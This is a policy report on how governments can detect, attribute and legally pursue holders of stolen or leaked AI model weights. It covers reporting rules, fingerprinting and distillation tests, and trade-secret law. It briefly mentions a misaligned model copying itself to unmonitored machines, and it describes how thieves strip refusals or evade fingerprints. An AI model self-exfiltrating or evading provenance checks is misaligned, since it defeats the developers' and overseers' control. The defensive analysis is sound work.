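# How governments can deal with parties that hold stolen or leaked AI model weights

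## What it means to hold model weights without permission

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best of its time, has billions of them, stored in computer files. Developers of closed models keep these files private, so customers can only send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. With enough computing power, someone who steals the files or obtains them after a leak can run the model, alter it and pass it on without going through the developer.

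Here, the developer is the organisation that trained the model and lawfully controlled its weights. A holder is a person, group, company or state that has a copy without the developer's permission. Governments have long dealt with parties in a roughly similar position, such as armed groups that control territory, states whose nuclear weapons other countries refuse to accept, and ransomware gangs that have a hospital's files. Much of what can be said about holders is based on analogy with those cases, because the record with AI itself is short.

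### What a holder needs, and which safeguards fall away

Weights are worth stealing because most of a model's cost lies in producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids both that expense and the research behind the model, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out.

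According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs two more things to use the model: computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The architecture is a weak barrier because a skilled person may be able to infer it from the weights. Nevo and colleagues estimated that the computing costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words.

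That price understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the hardware is already in place. The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models that developers release on purpose, notes that serving and adapting the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. A student with the files and only a laptop does hold the weights, but is not very dangerous until the files reach somebody with a data centre.

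Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. The developer adds others when it runs the model on its own servers, such as filters on inputs and outputs, watermarks on the output, logs, and staff who can close an account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because the models ran on a system it oversaw.

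A holder who runs a copy on other machines immediately escapes the outer layer of safeguards. The trained refusals come with the file, but the holder can remove them with fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Many users lack the skill or the incentive to do this, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, therefore went a little far when he told CBS News that safeguards on a model that anyone can download are "effectively meaningless". The report also describes training methods meant to make safeguards harder to remove, which OpenAI used in part for the models it released in 2025. But a developer that never meant to release a model has had less reason to use them. The report warns that stolen weights could come without any of the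 mitigations that accompany a deliberate release, and that a thief lacks the reputational, legal and commercial worries that restrain a company.

### Why a copied file differs from a stolen object

When a thief copies a developer's model weights, the developer loses exclusive control of them but keeps its own copy. Unlike the owner of a stolen painting, it isn't missing anything the police could bring back. It goes on serving customers exactly as before and may not notice the theft for a long time.

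The holder can copy the file and give copies away while keeping their own. If the police seize a server, they end the matter only if it held the only copy, and nothing on the server can prove that it did. Returning the weights means almost nothing when the holder can keep a copy, so the most a government can obtain is deletion and some reason to believe it happened.

Once a copy is public, even that is no longer possible. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Determined ones will find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

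A theft that the developer discovers early may still be containable, unlike a public download, because there are few copies at first and a thief who wants an advantage over others has a motive to keep the number small. That advantage also fades as open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, catch up. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. If that holds, a stolen frontier model would stay ahead of what the public can lawfully get for some months. The thief could still do serious harm in that time, and a general benchmark is a poor guide to any one dangerous skill.

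### Theft, leak, unauthorised transfer and distillation

People use "model theft" for several different events, and the right official response depends on which of them took place.

Theft is the taking of a copy by someone with no right to it, either an outsider who breaks in or an insider who abuses their position. In a leak, weights become available to people beyond those the developer trusted with them, and these people may not have broken into anything. An unauthorised transfer starts from lawful possession. For instance, some developers let a separate organisation run a model on its own premises. If that organisation breaches its contract by selling the files to a third company or shipping them to another country, the recipient becomes a holder without any hacking. A buyer who neither knew nor had reason to know where the copy came from is a good-faith acquirer, and has a much better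 case for lenient treatment than the seller.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, produces new weights rather than a copy of the original ones. A company that distils a model may break the developer's terms, but it does not hold the developer's weights. People can easily miss this distinction in political debate because most of the known complaints concern distillation. Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many such cases involving Chinese firms, whereas few cases involving stolen weights are known.

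### Who the holders might be

In this report, the holder is always a person, an organisation or a state. Some of the literature on weight security also counts the model itself as a possible thief. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, for example, lists a misaligned system that copies itself to unmonitored machines. This report excludes that case because it is a problem of control over AI, with no human party for a government to warn, sue or negotiate with.

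Banerjee's informal post, which its author calls hastily written, argues that selling public access to a stolen model would earn a state like Russia little, because OpenAI has more hardware and lower costs per user. A state would have stronger reasons to use the model for military purposes, surveillance and, above all, research. If a developer had an unreleased model that made its own AI research five times faster, a government that was behind in the race could run a stolen copy in secret and catch up. That government would want to keep the weights private, since publishing them would reveal the theft. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House's select committee on China, fears this case in particular. In letters to five AI companies in the autumn of 2026, he wrote that the theft of one advanced model could wipe out the American lead over China, as Alper reports.

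A *company* wants a product, or a cheaper way to make one. Banerjee thinks it could learn the architecture from the weights alone, but not much about how the developer did the training. A company also has customers, bank accounts and staff who travel, so it has more to lose than a foreign intelligence service. Companies are the holders most likely to want to make their possession lawful, and some will have acquired the weights in good faith.

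An *extortion group* has little use for the model and wants money, either from the developer for silence or from a buyer for the files. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more, but doubts it because a buyer could wait a few months for a free model that is nearly as good. A group that doubts it can sell the files would be more likely to demand a ransom from the developer. It can threaten to publish the weights, but it loses that leverage once it publishes them.

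The *insider* has lawful access at first and may act for money, a career, a grievance or a cause. Two American cases are similar, though neither involved weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had taken more than 2,000 pages on the chips and software behind Google's AI while setting up his own AI company in China, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In October 2026 US authorities arrested and charged an OpenAI employee over a hidden audio recorder, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), though this is so far only an accusation.

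Other holders are *members of the public* who downloaded a leaked copy. Most would be curious or want a good model for free, and some would have no idea that they weren't allowed to take the file. A few might spread it on principle, like the activists Banerjee mentions who believe that all models should be open. This group matters because of its size, since a government can write to one company but would achieve little by writing to fifty thousand anonymous accounts.

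A single copy can pass between several of these types of holder. Ding's case suggests how this can happen. He was both an employee and a founder, and prosecutors said he meant to benefit bodies controlled by the Chinese government. A government's options depend on who has the copy when it acts, which may not be whoever took it.

### Dealing with a holder and accepting its claim

Engagement means any official dealing with a holder, from a warning letter to a negotiated agreement. Recognition is an official act that accepts a party's legal status or claim. A police officer who talks to a kidnapper is engaging with him without accepting any such status or claim. If an agreement might be mistaken for recognition, negotiators can include a non-prejudice clause, which states that the agreement changes no party's legal status or claims.

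Officials worry about "giving legitimacy" to a holder, and the phrase hides three separate gains.

- A legal right to the weights. The developer grants the holder a licence after the fact, say, and the holder may from then on use the copy lawfully.
- Official standing. A regulator enters the holder in its register as the provider of the model and invites it to safety meetings, while leaving open who owns what.
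- Practical acceptance by customers and partners. A bank builds its customer service on the model because it is cheap and works.

These examples are invented, since no holder of a stolen frontier model has publicly asked for any of the three. But a holder can clearly gain the last without the others. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November on Chinese AI, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Their developers released those models openly, so the weights are not stolen, but American firms adopted them for their price and performance, without the US government's endorsement. A government that refuses all contact with a holder denies it official standing but may do nothing to stop it from gaining customers.

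### The record so far

According to Bengio and colleagues, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The RAND study did count one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, referring to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

The evidence for the year since is thinner. The Reuters story on Khanna's letters refers to few known cases of stolen weights rather than none, but this is weak evidence because the story may be counting leaks and the phrase comes from a machine translation. No one has shown that other intrusions at AI companies reached the weights. For example, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023.

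A record like that is only moderately reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. A state that had a stolen copy would keep quiet, and a developer has commercial reasons not to announce a loss. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt to get at their weights, which suggests that at least one well-placed member of Congress did not have it.

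### How well developers guard their weights

Nevo and colleagues at RAND developed the usual scale for measuring security, which has five levels. Each level describes the strongest kind of attack a system can probably withstand. They based the scale on interviews with 32 experts and estimates of which attackers could carry out each of about 38 attack methods.

| Level | What a system at this level should stop | Scale of the attack |
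|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but starts with access |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Operations that such groups can mount more than 100 times a year |
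| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets that such a state puts first |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below RAND's security level 3. It relied on two unnamed people who described security assessments. Reuters could not verify the claim, according to the version of its story that Daily Sabah carried. That version also calls the RAND levels a widely accepted set of standards, but the RAND study says they are "not meant to be used as a standard".

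Some named sources support the rating. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully" at level 3. It also reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers with advanced techniques, which is more telling because the admission goes against the company's interest. In the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic said that countering state-backed threats needed more investment, and OpenAI said that it used multiple layers of protection.

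If the rating is about right, security is strong enough to seriously hinder criminal gangs but not the strongest foreign intelligence services. Protection against insiders is incomplete, because the rating is "just below" level 3. These weaknesses are unlikely to be fixed quickly. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and thought the necessary measures might take around five years. A government preparing for a theft should therefore expect that the holder may well be another government, against which its courts and police can do the least.

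We have found no agreed policy on dealing with holders, but we have not searched systematically, so a government may have published one. Work on related problems is easier to find. The RAND study describes planning for the aftermath of a theft as important but leaves it out of scope. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partners recommend imposing costs on "illicit extraction", by which they appear to mean distillation. Khanna wrote to companies to ask what attempts they have seen and how they defend themselves.

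## Learning of a loss and proving who has the copy

Khanna had good reason to ask AI companies what attempts to steal their weights they had seen. The two American states that make developers report AI incidents don't require them to report most thefts of weights, and the European rule that covers such thefts is voluntary. Once a government hears of a loss, it still has to find the suspected model and prove that it is a copy, which is hard when the suspect only lets outsiders send the model questions.

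### Reporting duties

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, counts exfiltration of weights (their removal from the developer's systems) only when it "results in death or bodily injury". This limit was deliberate, since an analysis from the California Legislature lists among the bill's amendments a narrowing of some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". Developers therefore have no duty under this heading to report a theft of weights that hurts nobody.

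Another category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model's expert help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The definition mentions the developer's storage of the model, so a disaster caused with a stolen copy might qualify, but the report would come too late to prevent it. SB 53 also sets a 24-hour reporting deadline when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this deadline doesn't apply to a fresh theft either, because the theft must already count as a critical safety incident.

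New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same injury condition as California's. Its reporting deadline is much shorter and can start running as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company gains little by delaying its own conclusion that one has. A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

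The version that New York's legislature first passed went further, because developers would have had to report some thefts before anyone was hurt. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered the theft or inadvertent release of weights where this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to report the theft itself. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets a deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". A reasonable suspicion of a breach is enough to trigger the deadline, and the glossary counts even access to the weights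 by an unauthorised actor as exfiltration. Because the deadline applies when the model's "involvement" led to the breach, a developer might argue that its model was only the thing stolen, but the glossary's definition makes that argument hard to sustain.

| Rule | Which thefts of weights the developer must report | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law since January 2026 |
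| New York, RAISE Act | Those that result in death or bodily injury | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Law from January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious breaches, with no injury needed | 5 days from becoming aware | Voluntary |

A developer can decline to sign the Code and show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. It doesn't mention weights. A regulator could argue that losing them is serious harm to property, but a company that hadn't signed the Code would have grounds to dispute this.

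Authorities will therefore hear of many losses some other way, if they hear at all. Both American states let members of the public report incidents, and the EU Code expects developers to watch police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. In 2026 press reports revealed that unauthorised users had got into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had held back because of its hacking ability, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. The article doesn't claim that anyone copied the weights. A government might also learn of a theft from a ransom note, a disgruntled employee or a suspiciously good new product.

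### Comparing the files

Proving who has a copy is easiest when investigators have the suspect's files, either because police have seized a server or because the holder has published the weights. Investigators can start by comparing the files' cryptographic hashes with those of the original weights. A hash is a short string of characters computed from an entire file, and two files with the same hash can be treated as identical. But changing a single number in the weights changes the hash completely, so a mismatch doesn't clear the suspect, who may have fine-tuned the model or saved its weights at lower precision.

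If a copy has been altered, investigators can compare its weights with the original's statistically. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a method that relies on developers starting training with random weights. Separately trained models start from different random weights, while a copy shares the original's, and traces of these survive a good deal of later training. The method simulates many alternative versions of each model that would be equally likely if the two were unrelated, then checks whether the real pair is more alike than the simulated ones. If the real pair is more alike than all 999 simulated pairs, for example, the p-value is about 0.001, meaning that unrelated models would match that closely by chance about once in 1,000 times.

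The researchers ran their tests on all 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked when one model had been fine-tuned at length. Another version, which makes fewer assumptions about the models but gives no exact p-values, could also show which parts of one model came from which parts of another. The researchers used it to trace how Meta had cut down Llama 3.1-8B to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and it still worked when they retrained individual layers from scratch.

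This is probably the best technical evidence available, but it shows only that two models are related, not which came first or whether both descend from a third model that anyone may lawfully download. To settle those questions, a developer needs dated training records and saved intermediate versions of its model. It also has to let someone compare its secret weights with the suspect's, which it may be reluctant to do in a foreign court.

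### Testing a model from outside

A careful holder would keep the weights private and sell only the model's answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) divides fingerprinting, the techniques for tracing where a model came from, into white-box and black-box methods. White-box methods need the model's internals, and in practice they work for models whose weights are already open. Black-box methods need only the ability to send queries and read replies.

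A developer can prepare for black-box testing by planting a fingerprint in its model before any theft. It trains the model to give a particular reply to secret triggers that no ordinary user would type. If it later suspects a service of running a stolen copy, it sends the triggers and measures the share that produce the planted reply. *DNF* (2026) calls this share the fingerprint success rate, and in its experiments the planted reply was "I AM A LIVE".

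*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes what such a fingerprint must survive when a thief has the full weights and knows that a fingerprint may be there, but not what it looks like. The thief can fine-tune the model, cut parts out of it or reduce its precision, and can block odd-looking queries before they reach it. Gibberish triggers are easy to filter, but a customer might set off a natural-sounding one by accident.

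Reported success rates are high. *iSeal* (2025) compared 100 samples from models with and without its fingerprint and could separate the two completely, so a 100% success rate is feasible without false claims on the untouched models. It then fine-tuned the fingerprinted models on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, to see whether the mark would persist. This is a reasonable test of what a casual thief might do, but a state or a large company could retrain the model for far longer and on far more data. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) plants a whole owner signature and recovers it from the model's replies to natural questions, lowering average benchmark accuracy by at most 0.02. A signature also helps guard against a dishonest developer who finds an odd reply in a rival's model and claims to have planted it. To avoid being suspected of this, developers could also lodge a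 sealed list of triggers with a third party before releasing a model.

If the developer planted nothing in the model, it has to look for quirks the model already has. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports that TRAP, an older method that looks for an exact match, misses copies that a holder has fine-tuned or compressed. It also notes that unrelated models may give identical answers to natural questions because they have learned the same public facts, so matching answers can wrongly suggest a copy. Asking a model who made it is even less reliable, since a holder can change the answer with an instruction or a little fine-tuning, as *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) notes.

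Another approach uses the order of the training data. A language model tends to memorise text from late in its training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether a suspect model's behaviour reflects the order in which the developer's model was trained on its documents. An independently trained model's behaviour should not reflect that order, and the developer doesn't need to have planted anything. The tests require the developer's training data, and they are expensive because they need either a lot of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models. The study suggests that a developer worried about copyright claims could disclose only part of the training record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

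### Telling a copy from a distilled model

A test that finds a "link" between two models can mislead an official, because the link may come from distillation (training a new model on another model's replies) rather than from copied weights. The weight comparison in *Independence Tests for Language Models* separates the two cases best. A company that distils another firm's model starts from its own weights, so the test should find the two models independent even if they give similar answers. A planted trigger, a secret prompt and reply that the developer trained into its model, is also fairly good evidence of a copy, because the ordinary replies used for distillation would rarely include it. This evidence is weaker if the trigger might have appeared in the text that the distiller collected.

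The training-order test is harder to interpret. It tests whether a model arose independently of the developer's, and a model distilled from the developer's did not. Until someone shows that distillation doesn't produce a positive result, a positive result could mean either that the weights were copied or that the model was distilled.

Researchers increasingly build separate tests for modified copies and for distilled models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, offers a test for modified copies that needs access to the model's internals and a test for distillation that uses only its outputs. An investigator who can only send queries can therefore run only the distillation test, even though a case of suspected theft calls for the copy test. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes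 a way to test for distillation when the suspect model's weights are public, without the teacher model's weights or training data.

However, two models can resemble each other internally without one being a stolen copy of the other. Many large models contain sub-networks called "experts" and route each piece of text to some of them. *Leave It to the Experts* found that a student model can pick up its teacher's routing patterns through distillation.

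It can also be hard to tell whose outputs a model learned from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls the family trees of modern models "deeply entangled", since most leading models may already have learned from one another's outputs. The study needed carefully chosen test pairs for the right answers to be reasonably certain. If a Chinese model resembles an American one, both may have learned from a third, or from the chatbot text now common on the web.

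### Intelligence and forensic traces

No test of a model can show who took the weights or when. Investigators have to establish that from the developer's access logs, records of large transfers, payments, messages between the people involved, or an informant. Prosecutors in Linwei Ding's trial over the Google documents, for instance, did not have to show that two models were alike.

Such traces can also separate theft from distillation. Somebody who steals weights has to reach the place where the developer stores them and move out a very large file, while somebody who distils a model sends enormous numbers of queries through customer accounts and doesn't need access to the weights. According to a second article from Just Security, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's public interface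 in 2024. If the allegation is right, it is evidence of distillation, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek had OpenAI's weights.

An intelligence agency may be unwilling to reveal the basis for its attribution. It can tell ministers that it has high confidence, but outsiders cannot check this. Even if the attribution is right, logs alone may not establish whether a foreign state is legally responsible for what its hackers did.

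### What a positive result is worth

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when officials apply it to many models and few of them are copies. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026), a preliminary study of distillation, describes one such test. Chen and Du trained "shadow" models, some distilled and some independent, to learn how each kind scores, and then compared suspects with them. With the small models Qwen2.5-7B as teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as suspect, the test caught every distilled model in the trial (a true positive rate of 1.0) at a threshold meant to flag 2% of innocent ones (a significance level of 0.02).

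Suppose a test for copied weights were equally good, and a regulator used it on 500 models, one of which is a copy. The test flags the copy, along with about 2% of the other 499, or about ten models that aren't copies. Only one of the eleven flagged models is a copy, so the chance that any given flagged model is stolen is about 9%.

The general formula is:

P(copy | flag) = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

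Here p is the probability, before any test, that the model is a copy, t is the share of copies that the test flags, and f is the share of models that aren't copies that it also flags. In the example, p is 1/500, t is 1 and f is 0.02.

A regulator has several ways to raise the 9% chance that a flagged model is really a copy. A stricter test that wrongly flags only one model in 10,000 would raise it to about 95%. Running a second test with a 2% false-positive rate on the flagged models would raise it to about 83%, but only if the two tests' errors are unrelated, and the same shared training data could easily cause both tests to flag a model wrongly. Having a reason to suspect a particular company before testing helps most. If logs and informants already make it 50% likely that one company has the weights, a flag from the original 2% test raises that to 98%.

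All these figures depend on the 2% error rate measured in the laboratory holding in the field. That rate is probably optimistic, because Chen and Du worked with models thousands of times cheaper to train than a frontier model, and nobody had tried to disguise the suspect models.

### Making a claimant prove possession

Sometimes a party openly claims to have the weights, perhaps to demand money or a licence, and the government must check whether the claim is true. A party without the weights could show a few leaked documents or quote answers from the developer's own public service. An official can guard against this by having the developer choose the test.

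A developer can test whether a claimant has the weights by asking about random parts of the file. The developer picks a hundred blocks of the weights and a new random number, and the claimant must return a hash of each block combined with that number. The developer computes the same hashes from its own copy and compares them. Nobody has to send any weights, and the claimant can't reuse an old answer because the random number is new. A claimant who has only 90% of the file has about a one in 38,000 chance of having all hundred blocks. Cryptographers developed similar checks to let customers confirm that a cloud company still has their files. As far as is publicly known, nobody has tested this kind of check on a thief.

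If the claimant has only an altered copy, the hashes won't match. The official can then ask for the actual numbers in a few small blocks and have the developer compare them statistically with the original weights.

Asking the claimant to run the model on chosen prompts is easier but less reliable, because a claimant without the weights can send the prompts to the developer's public service and return its replies. The developer can check its logs for those prompts, or ask for something its service never reveals, such as the values inside the network at a given layer. If the model is unreleased, a claimant can't fake the replies this way without an insider's access.

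Officials should avoid asking for the complete weights as proof, since that creates another copy that could leak. They also need someone other than the developer to oversee the comparison, because a developer worried about its share price may be tempted to deny a match. A successful test shows that the claimant has the file or can reach someone who does, but not how many other copies exist or whether the claimant stole it.

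### How much evidence each step needs

There is no agreed scale for how much proof a government needs before dealing with a holder in a particular way, so the best guide is how much harm a mistake would do and whether the government could undo it.

A *private warning* needs the least evidence. One positive test, plus some reason to suspect this company in particular, is enough to justify a letter asking where its model came from. If the suspicion is wrong, the company can offer its files for comparison, and little harm is done. After receiving the letter, a good-faith acquirer can also no longer claim that it had no reason to know the weights were stolen or leaked.

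A public accusation is hard to take back. Before making one, a government should be able to name the model, say whether it alleges theft or distillation, and give a test result with an error rate that an independent expert has checked. Publishing the method shows the holder what to remove, so a government may prefer to let a few outside experts examine the triggers in confidence.

Sanctions can ruin a company and hurt customers who did nothing wrong, so they call for evidence that the model is a copy and evidence that links the company to the theft or to knowing use of the copy. Agencies can usually act on secret intelligence and on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court, which makes it more important that someone inside government first tries to disprove the case.

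In a *prosecution*, the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt what the defendant did and knew. Logs, messages and witnesses matter more for this than any resemblance between models, and a fingerprint would mainly corroborate them. The defence will ask about the fingerprint's false positive rate. A prosecutor who can't disclose an intelligence source may have to proceed without that source's evidence.

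### Bessent's "watermarks"

On 21 July 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a television interview that the government was "finding watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models" (Reuters, in The Standard, *US 'watermarks' found on Chinese AI models, Bessent tells Fox Business*). Five days earlier the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model.

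The longer quotations in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'* suggest that Bessent was describing distillation. He spoke of "hundreds of millions of hits" on American models and of attempts to reconstruct their thought process. But he also called the practice theft and compared the results to counterfeit goods, so a listener could easily think that Chinese companies had stolen the weights.

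The word "watermark" could refer to several things, so it doesn't settle the matter. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's outputs, and another model trained on enough of those outputs may pick it up. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes text watermarks from model fingerprints and argues that text watermarks aren't enough to establish who owns a model. If Bessent meant a planted fingerprint, that would be better evidence that the weights were copied. He may also have meant something looser, such as a Chinese model identifying itself as an American one, which could result from training on chatbot transcripts from the public web.

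In the reported remarks, he didn't name a test, an error rate or a particular model carrying a mark, or say who had done the analysis. "Many of the Chinese models" also suggests that a large number of models were checked, which makes false alarms more likely. Even if every mark was real, his statement doesn't show whether anyone copied weights, which company did what, or whether it took the outputs from an American developer's service or found them online. The statement was a fair reason to open an inquiry, which is roughly what he promised, but it was much too little to justify sanctions.

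China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The denial doesn't disprove Bessent's claim, but because no test had been published, the ministry had nothing specific to answer.

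A day after the interview, Bessent wrote more precisely that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). The Entity List is the US register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American technology. Bessent's wording implies that some distillation is lawful, and existing law determines which.

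## What existing law says about the holder

Existing law treats copying weights much more harshly than distillation, mainly because of trade-secret law. Trade-secret law also gives a developer its best claim against a holder. Copyright, computer-crime law, stolen-property law and export control add less than one might expect. No court has publicly ruled on stolen frontier weights, so most of what follows applies older statutes and cases to them.

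### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in US federal court. Information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well. The statute requires only reasonable security, so a developer that can seriously hinder criminal gangs should pass even if it can't reliably stop advanced state hackers. A holder might still argue that the developer's security was too weak, and could cite Anthropic's admission that its measures were insufficient against such hackers.

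Anyone who steals the weights is liable. So is anyone who acquires them and knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained them by improper means such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. A good-faith acquirer's liability depends on when it learns this. Suppose a company buys a model in March, believing it is properly licensed, and in June gets a letter from the developer saying the weights were stolen. The company isn't liable for using the model before the letter, but it is liable if it keeps using it afterwards.

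EU Directive 2016/943, which harmonises civil trade-secret law across the member states, works in much the same way. It covers a person who knew or should have known that the secret came, directly or indirectly, from someone using or disclosing it unlawfully, even if the copy passed through a chain of resellers. It also covers goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. A developer could use this rule against a product built on an altered copy, but if the product is an online service, a court would first have to accept that it counts as "goods".

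Courts in both systems can order a holder to stop using the weights or, in rare cases, let it continue for a fee. Under the directive, the holder must have been innocent at first, stopping must cause it disproportionate harm, and money must reasonably compensate the owner. The American statute allows a royalty instead of a ban when exceptional circumstances would make a ban unfair. A hospital that had innocently built its records system on a stolen model might qualify. This is the closest existing law comes to giving a holder permission, and a judge can grant it over the developer's objection.

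In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, or to receive, buy or possess one knowing it was stolen. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, and prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Ordinary trade-secret theft carries up to ten years, and they must show that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of both offences. An activist who published weights on principle would be harder to convict, because he could argue that he didn't intend anyone to profit. The EU directive creates no crimes, so prosecutors in Europe depend on national law.

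Distillation is much easier to defend under trade-secret law. The American statute expressly permits reverse engineering, and a company that trains a model on answers it has bought can claim to be doing that. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to copy a large part of a database of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. A court might reason similarly about a company that used thousands of fake accounts to extract a model's abilities. Bessent's distinction between lawful distillation and covert, industrial-scale theft would probably have to depend on a similar argument.

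### What a public leak does to secrecy

Information stops being a trade secret once it becomes generally known, even if a criminal disclosed it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), the body that licensed DVD encryption sued a man who had reposted a program for breaking it. A California appeals court overturned the order against him because the program had spread online so quickly that it had probably stopped being secret before he posted it. The court added that an obscure or short-lived posting does not necessarily destroy a secret.

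By this reasoning, weights that sit on a little-known forum for two days could still be a trade secret, but weights that thousands of people are sharing probably couldn't. The person who published them would still owe damages for destroying the secret. Somebody who downloaded them a month later would probably owe nothing under trade-secret law, even if the file had "leaked" in its name, because the weights would no longer be a secret.

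A developer has to get copies taken down within hours or days. Officials should think carefully before publicly confirming a small leak, since doing so would lead more people to look for the file.

### Suing a foreign company

The American trade-secret statutes apply to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation, or if someone commits an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States. That act doesn't have to be the theft. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), engineers left Motorola's Malaysian office for the Chinese radio maker Hytera and took thousands of confidential files with them. A US appeals court allowed damages based on Hytera's worldwide sales because the company had promoted the radios at American trade shows. A developer could make a similar claim against a foreign holder that advertised a stolen model to American customers.

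A company with no American customers or assets could ignore the judgment. The developer might then sue where the company is based. Members of the World Trade Organization must protect trade secrets, including against third parties who knew of the wrongdoing or were grossly negligent in not knowing. How well this protects the developer depends on the local courts, where it would have to prove its case without exposing the weights.

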